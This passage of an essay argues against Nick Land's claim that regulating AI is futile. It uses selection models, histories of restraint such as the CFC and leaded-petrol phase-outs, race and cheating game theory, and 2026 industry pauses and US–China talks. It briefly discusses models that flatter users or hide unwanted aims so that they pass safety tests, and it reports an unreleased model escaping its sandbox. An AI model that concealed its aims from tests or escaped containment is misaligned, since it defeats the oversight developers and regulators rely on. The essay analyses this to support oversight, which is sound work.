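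The developer could then add cases like that one to the training, but the model might learn to be frank about business plans and still flatter people about their poems. A regulator would face the same difficulty, because a developer could pass a required test by training the model on similar cases, without making it safer in other situations.

This does little to support Land's claim, though. A model that behaves well in one context and badly in another is inconsistent, which is different from abandoning its goals to pursue intelligence. If anything, unreliable training is a reason for outside checks before a model is released.

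### When selection is weak

Land's argument shows that regulation is futile only if selection among AIs would be strong under every feasible set of rules. Its strength depends partly on the number of competitors.

The statistician Patrick Moran published a simple model of this for genes in 1958. A population has a fixed size, *N*. At each step one member makes a copy of itself, and the copy replaces a member at random. If one member is *r* times as likely as each of the others to be the one that copies itself, its descendants will eventually take over the whole population with probability

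(1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*ᴺ).

If one AI out of five has a 1% advantage, so that *r* is 1.01, its chance of taking over is 20.4%, compared with 20% if it had no advantage. In a population of a million, the same 1% raises the chance from one in a million to about one in a hundred. These figures are only an illustration, because AI systems don't replace one another at random, but they show why small advantages matter little when there are few competitors. Large advantages still matter. An AI that was twice as likely to copy itself as each of its four rivals would take over about half the time.

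The speed at which AIs are replaced also matters. Suppose one AI in a thousand cares only about improving itself, and that this type grows 1% faster than the rest in each generation. It will take about 700 generations to make up half the total. That is 700 years if companies replace their models once a year, which gives governments plenty of time to notice, but less than two years if AIs redesign themselves every day. Land's fear is most plausible when redesign is this fast, but a rule could slow it down, for instance by requiring a person to approve each redesign.

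Finally, selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and people can change the environment. A modern dairy cow produces far more milk than a calf needs. In the wild she would probably lose out to cows that spent the energy on staying alive, but farmers breed from the best milkers, so dairy cows are common. Negarestani makes a similar point and draws on Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary who wrote a general theory of organisation. Bogdanov thought people could remodel the environment that does the selecting, whereas Land treats one kind of market competition as if it were nature.

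At present the AI market mostly rewards models that do what customers ask. A coding assistant that neglected its work in order to improve itself would soon lose its users. Customers can also reward the wrong things, such as flattery, but flattery isn't one of the basic drives either.

Rules could push further in the same direction. A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive* suggests that if people delete every AI that tries to do something it shouldn't, selection pressure will favour friendly ones, provided that AI develops very slowly and the AIs don't deceive anyone.

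The condition about deception is harder to meet. Suppose 100 models out of 1,000 have aims their developers didn't want, and half of those 100 hide them. A test that finds the other 50 cuts the share of bad models from 10% to about 5%. But the remaining bad models can all pass the test, and so can their copies, so repeating it will remove none of them. The inspectors would need a different test, preferably one the developers hadn't seen when they trained the models.

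## Whether profitable technologies have been restrained before

The futility argument also assumes that restraints on capitalism have not lasted. Some of the best evidence against this comes from Land. In *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), his book on the French writer Georges Bataille, he wrote that capitalism had never existed "as an achieved system" and that political intervention had always been there, "restraining the more nihilistic potentialities of competition". Lyddon quotes the passage in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*. Land still held this view in 2013, when he complained that anti-capitalism had dragged capitalism back into a "self-conserving social structure".

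China is Land's main example of capitalism being successfully contained. He told Lê that this containment ended only with the "century of humiliation", the foreign invasions and unequal treaties that began with the First Opium War in 1839. The Communists then shut capitalism down again, until Deng Xiaoping allowed it back after 1978. Land thinks the present government is constantly asking whether it can "lock [capitalism] back down again".

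If Land is right about China, a restraint on capitalism lasted there for centuries, but he may be wrong. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, was about as commercial and prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that England pulled ahead largely because of coal and colonies. If Pomeranz is right, China's rulers weren't containing capitalism especially well, and Land can't use China as his example.

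Land agreed with Lê that politics sets only capitalism's speed, which would make even containment "the maximal version of political deceleration". On this view, if China had kept capitalism out for a thousand years, it would only have slowed capitalism down. A delay that long might satisfy a regulator, so it matters how long restraints on particular technologies have lasted.

### Restraints that held

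In the 1920s the American engineer Thomas Midgley helped develop two very profitable products, leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in fridges and aerosols. Governments have since ended nearly all use of both.

Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields us from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country has ratified it. They have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol bans, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The chemicals stay in the air for decades, so the layer is slow to recover. The UN's weather agency, the WMO, expects it to recover by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to its *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms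 long-term recovery trend*.

Some people did cheat. In 2018, scientists sampling the air at remote stations reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. By 2019, emissions had fallen steeply.

The treaty also has a gap. Negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because they expected this use to decline and only about 0.5% to escape. Down To Earth reports that the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. The leak is therefore about nineteen times what it would have been in 2000 at the rate the negotiators assumed. It could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years, but most of the treaty's benefit would remain.

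Leaded petrol took much longer to phase out. American companies began selling it in 1923, and doctors warned almost immediately that it would poison people. The United States started to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. More than a hundred countries were still using it in the early 2000s. Algeria was the last to stop selling it, in July 2021.

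The industry resisted. In 2010 Innospec, which by then made most of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in London to conspiring to bribe Indonesian officials to keep buying it. Indonesia had by then switched to unleaded petrol. So the restraint held against people with money at stake, but it came half a century after the first warnings, which offers little reassurance about a fast-moving technology.

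With human cloning, governments acted before there was an industry. After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning, and many countries banned it. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf went through old issues of *WIRED* to see what people expected. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed wrote there that "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." In February 2001 the magazine announced on its cover that somebody would clone a human within twelve months. The president of one biotechnology company thought it had probably happened already, because it was "too bloody easy".

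A quarter of a century later, there is still no good evidence that anyone has cloned a human, even though no binding world treaty forbids it. The UN adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning. Karpf thinks the forecasters imagined a lone genius breaking the rules, whereas real science needs a laboratory, money and a whole team, all of whom would be risking their careers. Technical difficulty must have helped too. Dolly took 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018, they got two healthy babies from 79 embryos.

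The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did break the rules on a related technology. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their own children could inherit the changes. A third child followed, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. By the end of 2025 nobody else was known to have done the same, although some American start-ups were working towards it. One person can evidently defeat such a ban without starting a race.

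Barnett and colleagues have a point when they discount cloning, since it is easy to give up something few people want to buy. Cloning is better evidence that confident predictions can be wrong than that governments can stop people from pursuing a very profitable technology.

### Restraints that failed, or half failed

Carbon emissions are the most obvious failure. Governments agreed in Rio in 1992 to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from roughly 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. Some countries did much better. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024, and its emissions are about half what they were in 1990, though part of the fall came from importing goods it used to make.

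Banks found ways around their rules while mostly obeying them. The Basel agreement of 1988 required a bank to have £8 million of capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, for every £100 million it lent to ordinary companies. For mortgages it needed £4 million. If the bank moved the mortgages into a separate company and promised that company a credit line of less than a year, the bank needed no capital for the promise. When the loans went bad, the risk returned to the banks, and in December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of such assets onto its own books. Regulators tightened the rules after the crash, when people had already lost their jobs and homes.

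Corporate tax is a good test of whether competition weakens restraints, although it isn't a technology. Countries cut their rates to attract companies, and the average across the places the OECD tracks fell from 28% in 2000 to about 21% in 2024. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum of 15% for the largest companies, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main provisions. These changes suggest that competition does weaken restraints, but if it overrode all of them we would expect rates near zero, and the average has levelled off well above that.

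Barnett and colleagues give examples of restraints that failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs abroad. (Samuel Slater memorized how a cotton mill worked, left England in 1789, and built one in Rhode Island.) In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Their example of Catholic kings who censored the printing press is less convincing, because Spain and Italy stayed Catholic.

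Encryption is the most worrying of these precedents for AI, since an open-weight model is also a file that anyone can copy.

### Longer lists, and what they leave out

These are only a few cases, and I could have been unlucky or lucky in the choice of them.

Grace (2022) gives a much longer list in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She names about ten kinds of valuable technology that she thinks people have slowed out of caution, and argues that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

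Her examples vary in strength. American regulators stopped trials of vaccines against strep A, a dangerous bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s. But no vaccine had been licensed twenty years after they lifted the ban, so the science must have been hard as well. In 1974, biologists sensibly paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, but they resumed under guidelines within about two years, and by 1982 companies were selling insulin made this way. Fracking supports Land's argument better than Grace's, because France banned it while the United States used it to become the world's largest oil producer.

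In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives several dozen more cases, from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet internet. Many are weapons or state projects that never had customers, and some are weak examples of restraint. The flying shuttle, a simple improvement to the loom, took five thousand years to appear because nobody thought of it, not because anyone held it back. Japan's 250-year "firearms ban" was closer to strict control, and farmers kept guns to scare off animals. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but petrol cars also went further and soon cost much less. His best story is about English sawmills, which investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

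Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint and says that many need much more analysis. Even if all of them were sound, we couldn't work out how often restraint works without knowing how often it was tried. The success rate would be 80% if people had tried to restrain 200 technologies, but only 1% if they had tried to restrain 16,000. Someone looking for cases of restraint will also tend to count technologies that were simply bad ideas.

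The Verfassungsblog essay points out a bias in the other direction too. Weapons that countries gave up get less attention than those they built, and people may assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. So nobody knows how often restraint succeeds, but one well-documented success is enough to refute the claim that it never lasts.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three cases more closely, including nuclear power. It reports that safety oversight made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Part of the damage came from builders getting less practice, which created a feedback loop that worked against the technology. Suppose each doubling of the number of plants cuts the cost of the next one by 20%. After five doublings, a plant costs 33% of the original price, but if opposition stops construction after two,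 it still costs 64%, and fewer people want one.

AI Impacts also gives a good reason to doubt its own cases. Society might have gained enormously from cleaner air or an earlier vaccine, but no company could have captured most of that gain, so it isn't clear that anyone resisted a very strong temptation.

### Why some restraints hold

Four conditions go a long way towards separating the successes from the failures.

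| Restraint | Who had to comply | Cheap substitute | Violations visible | Profit given up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Few producers | Yes, soon after the treaty | Yes, in the air | Small | Held |
| Leaded petrol | Few makers of the additive | Yes | Yes, in the fuel | Small | Held, very late |
| Cloning and heritable gene editing | Few capable teams | Yes, other fertility treatment | Partly | Small so far | Held, with one known offender |
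| Carbon emissions | Almost everyone | Only recently | Mostly | Very large | Failed worldwide, worked in places |
| Bank capital | Thousands of banks | No | Poorly | Large | Failed, then tightened |
| Corporate tax | Most governments | No | Partly | Large | Partly held |
| Encryption | Anyone with a computer | No | Poorly | Large | Failed |
| Frontier AI | Few developers, for now | Depends on the rule | Partly | Very large | Not yet known |

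The strongest reason to think frontier AI can be restrained is that only a handful of companies can train the most capable models. This could change. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that if catastrophically dangerous systems came to exist, governments would need to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run them. Restraining AI would then be less like phasing out CFCs, which few companies made, and more like controlling encryption, which anyone with a computer can run.

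Anyone can see a nuclear power station being built, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that monitoring is feasible largely because so few factories can make advanced chips (see "What frontier AI rules can take hold of, and what they have done so far"). Monitoring also needs continued funding, which is a problem even for the ozone treaty. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing.

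Profit makes AI a very poor candidate for restraint. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the revenue of DuPont, their largest producer, whereas an AI company's models are its whole business. A commenter on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, much sooner than with a nuclear plant. AI companies also have something to sell at every stage, and Maas notes that technologies with nothing to sell along the way were easier to abandon.

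Having a substitute matters most, and Barnett and colleagues are right that restraint is easier when one exists. But it needn't exist before the restraint is proposed. DuPont largely stopped looking for alternatives to CFCs in the early 1980s because nobody would pay more for an alternative unless a law required it, and it started again when a law became likely. Drago makes a similar point about renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal.

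The restraint on CFCs lasted because governments kept revising it as substitutes caused new problems. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains that the first replacements also damaged the ozone layer, though less, and that the next ones turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, countries agreed on an amendment to cut those as well, and the WMO counts 164 parties to it.

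The bans on CFCs and leaded petrol each removed a harmful ingredient while letting people keep their fridges and cars. Requiring AI companies to test their models, or to block help with biological weapons, is fairly similar, because customers still get a capable model. A ban on training more capable models is more like a ban on cars. Judging by history, the narrower rules have a decent chance of working, and a long pause has a much smaller one.

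A restraint that usually holds would not be enough for AI if a single system could cause a global catastrophe. AI Impacts observes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount that people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. When He Jiankui broke the restraint on editing human embryos, the three children born as a result posed no danger to everyone else.

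### What would count against Land

Land could answer that none of these successes restrained capitalism, since DuPont swapped one chemical for another and went on making money. This is a fair defence of his theory of capital, but it doesn't show that regulating AI is futile. Regulators don't need to stop capitalism to make AI models safer, just as the negotiators in Montreal didn't need to stop it to phase out CFCs.

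His other answer is Lê's, that every restraint is only a delay. Nobody sells leaded petrol for cars today, but somebody might in 2150, and somebody might yet clone a person. If a follower of Land can say this however long a restraint has lasted, no possible history would count against the claim, so it doesn't tell us what to expect. Land almost admits this in his comparison with Calvinism, where the stronger side is the one on which the plan can't fail. That is hard to reconcile with "Teleoplexy", where he treated the outcome as a prediction that could be false.

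Delays can also be worthwhile. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI often assume they have gained "essentially zero time" unless they can stall it forever, and calls this a bad mental habit. Some restraints are meant to be temporary. Semafor describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier research for a while so that the industry can work on safety.

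*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show why a delay can be valuable when a technology is hard to reverse. As a simplified example, suppose a new technology is equally likely to bring £100 billion of benefits or do £300 billion of damage. Building it now loses £100 billion on average, and never building it gains nothing. Waiting until researchers know which it is, and then building it only if it is safe, gains £50 billion on average, less the cost of waiting. Waiting has this advantage only if people can still reject the technology afterwards. If the destination is fixed, as in Lê's account, they can't, and a delay would be useful only for getting ready.

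The best way to repair the claim is to give it a time limit. "No restraint on a profitable technology lasts twenty years" is testable but false, because the CFC treaty has lasted nearly forty. A more promising version would follow Barnett and colleagues in covering only technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. One such claim might be that no government will keep an AI capability off the market for more than two years after a company could first have sold it.

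The claim could also be about how much rules can slow AI. Suppose developers would otherwise quadruple the compute in their largest training runs every year, and a rule holds them to doubling it. After five years they would be using 32 times as much as at the start instead of 1,024 times, and they would take ten years to reach 1,024. That would clearly refute the claim that rules can't slow AI by more than a tenth. But it is hard to know what developers would have done without the rule, so both sides would need to write down their forecasts before it took effect.

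Even if the two-year version were true, regulation would be futile only if nobody could do anything useful with two years.

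## Whether rivals will undo any restraint

A government can regulate only the companies within its reach. If it slows them down, companies elsewhere may overtake them and build the same AI less carefully. This is the strongest argument that regulating frontier AI is futile, and it doesn't depend on Land's theory of capitalism.

Land made the argument in a 2015 lecture course for the New Centre, where he imagined Anthropol, a world security agency meant to protect humanity from AI. According to an online summary of the course, *Anthropol*, he thought no existing institution could solve the agency's coordination problem. He thought American safety rules would stop working at once if they slowed development even slightly and Chinese companies ignored them. Military uses made this worse, in his view, because anyone who could build robots that were better at killing would have an overwhelming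 reason to do so, whatever treaties they had signed. His later remark to Lê that capitalism exploits the coordination problem rests on the same idea.

How much of a restraint rivals can undo depends on how much it slows companies down, and many rules hardly slow them at all. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of their rivals, and a testing law makes their progress 1% slower. They would lose less than four days a year, so their rivals would need about fifty years to catch up. A complete halt would use up the lead in six months.

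### Choices that nobody likes

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) gave this kind of trap its best-known name. Moloch is a god of child sacrifice who stands for industrial civilisation in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Alexander imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes a profit. If they all run filters, which cost $300 a month each, every farm earns $700. But a farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1, so every farmer has a reason to switch it off, and they all end up with no profit.

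The farmers could escape if somebody had the power to make them all run filters. Alexander lists such coordination among the things that stop competition from destroying everything people value, along with spare resources, physical limits and the need to please customers. He is more pessimistic about the long run, because even a well-run country has to compete with others. He thinks only a superintelligence with human values could end the competition for good. This is a reason to worry about the next few centuries, but we can't infer from it whether a particular rule would hold for the next ten years.

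The political scientist Allan Dafoe explained in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) how competition can make technology, viewed on a large scale, seem to develop along a path that nobody chose. People choose freely among designs, but societies that reject a technology with military or economic advantages tend to lose ground to those that adopt it.

Japan fits this account quite well. Its rulers could keep guns under strict control while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army and industry within a few decades. But Dafoe's mechanism is strongest when competition is intense, and it applies more to the broad direction of a society over a long time than to the details of any one technology. It can explain why Japan industrialised, but we can't use it to determine whether Japanese factories had to be unsafe.

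### A race to be first

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if another team wins safely, depending on how much the teams dislike one another.

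Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. They are such bitter enemies that each considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can choose slightly less than 0.3 and win. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, where the follower can't get ahead even by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 80%.

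If each team instead thinks the other's safe victory is three quarters as good as its own, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8. The follower gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 by losing. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.6, so it would gain nothing. The chance of disaster falls to 20%, although neither team has become better at making AI safe.

Armstrong and colleagues draw the teams' capabilities at random and find that more teams usually mean more danger, because the best two tend to be closer in capability, which leaves the leader less room for precautions. When the teams are bitter enemies and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

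They also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the same figures are 50% and 80%. A team that can see a rival just ahead knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. Without that information, giving up safety only slightly improves its chance of winning.

Regulators who want more disclosure could require companies to reveal their precautions without revealing how close they are to a breakthrough. This would avoid the apparent conflict with the model, in which the information is about how capable the teams are.

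The model leaves out laws, but one is easy to add. Suppose a government requires a safety level of at least 0.3 in the earlier case of bitter enemies with a gap of 0.2.

| Who must obey the rule | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| Only the leader | The follower | Just under 0.1 | About 90% |
| Both teams | The leader | 0.5 | 50% |

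In the middle row, as in Land's argument, the rule holds back the more careful team, the other team wins, and the world is worse off. A stricter rule of 0.5 for the leader alone would cut the risk to about 70%, because the follower could be a little more careful too, but the follower would still win. When the rule covers both teams, the leader can be safer than the rule requires without fear of being undercut. So the model supports the argument that regulation is futile only if a common rule is impossible.

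### How quickly cheating has to come to light

Countries that agree on a common rule may still cheat. Suppose two countries promise to limit AI training, and each decides every month whether to keep the promise. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated than if both did.

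The game changes when it goes on month after month, because each country can keep its promise until it catches the other cheating and then stop for good. Suppose it takes *k* months to catch a cheat. The cheat gains 2 a month for *k* months (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 a month for ever (1 instead of 3). If next month matters *d* times as much as this month, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*d*ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

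With *d* at 0.9, 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, so the agreement survives if cheating takes six months to discover, but not seven. When the prize for cheating alone is 9 instead of 5, the limit drops to two months. An agreement can last despite some violations, but only if inspectors find them quickly, and they have to be faster when there is more to gain from cheating.

This calculation assumes that a cheat can still be punished later. If six months of secret work could produce an AI that gave one country permanent control, retaliation in month seven would come too late. Land had something similar in mind when he told his students that if the threat has already appeared, "it is already over". In that case, inspectors would have to look for preparations, such as large unexplained data centres, rather than wait for the result.

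### When restraint depends on trust

The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that each country would most like to race while the other holds back. A government might not want that if it thought it could lose control of what it built. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and holding back alone is worth 0.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. If a government thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, so it beats racing only when *p* is above 75%. The outcome is stable if both countries hold back, each confident that the other will, but it is also stable if both race, even though each would prefer that both held back.

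A hyperstition can make itself real here by changing what each government expects of the other. Suppose both think there is an 80% chance that the other will hold back, so both do. Then confident essays persuade them that nobody can stop AI, and the 80% falls to 70%. Both start racing, and the essays appear to have been right, though neither country's interests or technology have changed.

*Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops*, an academic account of hyperstition, includes "unbelief" among its elements. This fits the game well, because a government that doesn't believe the race is inevitable can still race if it suspects that the other government believes it is.

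Optimism alone won't fix this, because a government that trusts a rival who wants to race will get 0. It is safer to reduce the harm from misplaced trust. If holding back alone gave a country 2 instead of 0, restraint would make sense at a 50% chance that its rival would hold back too. A country can limit its losses by having a long lead, protecting its models from theft, or staying ready to resume work at short notice.

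It isn't obvious which game-theory model fits the rivalry between the United States and China. In the Anthropol lectures, Land used Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilisations have to treat one another as threats because they can't know one another's intentions. But the United States and China can talk, trade and spy on each other, so they know far more about each other than Liu's civilisations do.

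There is also some evidence that people inside the industry have the preferences of an assurance game. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the letter as the starting point for a set of proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*. But employees don't decide what their companies do, or what China does.

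### What happened with weapons

Rival countries had strong reasons to race for nuclear weapons, but the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine 15 to 25 countries having the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. The end of the Cold War explains much of the fall in warheads, and American promises to defend allies explain some of the restraint elsewhere, so treaties were only part of the cause.

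The treaties that worked best dealt with things the other side could count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could see. Both then fitted several warheads to each missile, and the number of warheads kept rising. A 1987 treaty went further, eliminating 2,692 shorter-range missiles and letting each side inspect the other's bases. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian missile that violated it. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

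All of these restraints were partial and most of them ended, which gives some support to the view that rivals undo any restraint. But neither country rebuilt the missiles it destroyed under the 1987 treaty, and both kept to most of its terms for about a quarter of a century. We would expect this in the repeated game when each side can find out fairly quickly what the other is doing.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a much worse precedent. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty banning them took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, the government blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions,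 but they didn't learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect. That delay was far too long for the threat of retaliation to work.

Even so, the United States didn't restart its biological weapons programme when it learned of the Soviet breach. It already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs, so it lost little by keeping its promise.

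Frontier AI is worth far more to a country than anthrax, so a government that discovered a secret Chinese training run probably wouldn't ignore it. But some AI rules, like the ban on germ weapons, forbid things that give a country little advantage over its rivals. A government gains no advantage over China by letting its own citizens use a chatbot to make a pathogen, so it has a reason to require safeguards even if China doesn't, although foreign open-weight models may make them less effective.

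### Anthropic's six weeks

Companies have recently tried some restraint of their own. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused its frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026) reported the pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January.

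Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained the six-week delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No accident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

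Competition doesn't make all restraint impossible, since both companies did this. But OpenAI had just had a serious scare, and Anthropic gave up only weeks, so we still don't know whether a company would give up its lead for a year.

The effect on the pace of AI seems to have been tiny. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project that Anthropic's six-week delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so most of the progress continued. But slowing the field wasn't Anthropic's main aim, and the delay will still have been useful if it stops somebody from stealing Anthropic's model.

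Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of such waits. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of a cap on the share of compute that companies may spend on making AI more capable.

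| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work (Lifland); 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all office work (Lifland) |
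| 15% cap on compute, from January 2027 | About a year until AI research becomes explosively fast (Larsen and Dean) |

These estimates are very uncertain, and they don't confirm one another because they all come from the AI Futures Project or its model. But they suggest that rules can gain months, and perhaps a year. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. Of the measures in the table, only the compute cap comes close to gaining that much time. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

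Amodei thinks competition can also spread good behaviour. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in defending his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete for staff as well as customers. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which gives its rivals a reason to race too.

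The law itself creates some of the pressure on AI companies to race. Amodei notes that certain agreements between them to slow down would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. A government could make an exception for safety, which would give the companies at least one fewer reason to race.

### What a country can do alone

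Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead over China is far too short for that. So far he agrees with Land. But he concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

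Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In the assurance game, he gives more weight to the payoff of 0 for a country that holds back alone. Lifland thinks a country can find out whether its rival will cooperate before it loses much.

A pause or slowdown in America might also slow China. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, and could also steal algorithms. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy.

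Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and both countries are progressing at the same speed. The United States then halves its speed. If China carries on as before, it catches up in a year. But if 40% of China's progress had come from copying American work, and that part halves as well, its overall speed falls by a fifth and it needs 20 months. China still catches up in this example, but negotiators could use the extra eight months.

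### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. It came up during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), matches the American one except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

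Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods of testing models and warn each other directly about serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Shared tests could help with trust, because each side would better understand what the other considers dangerous. But neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

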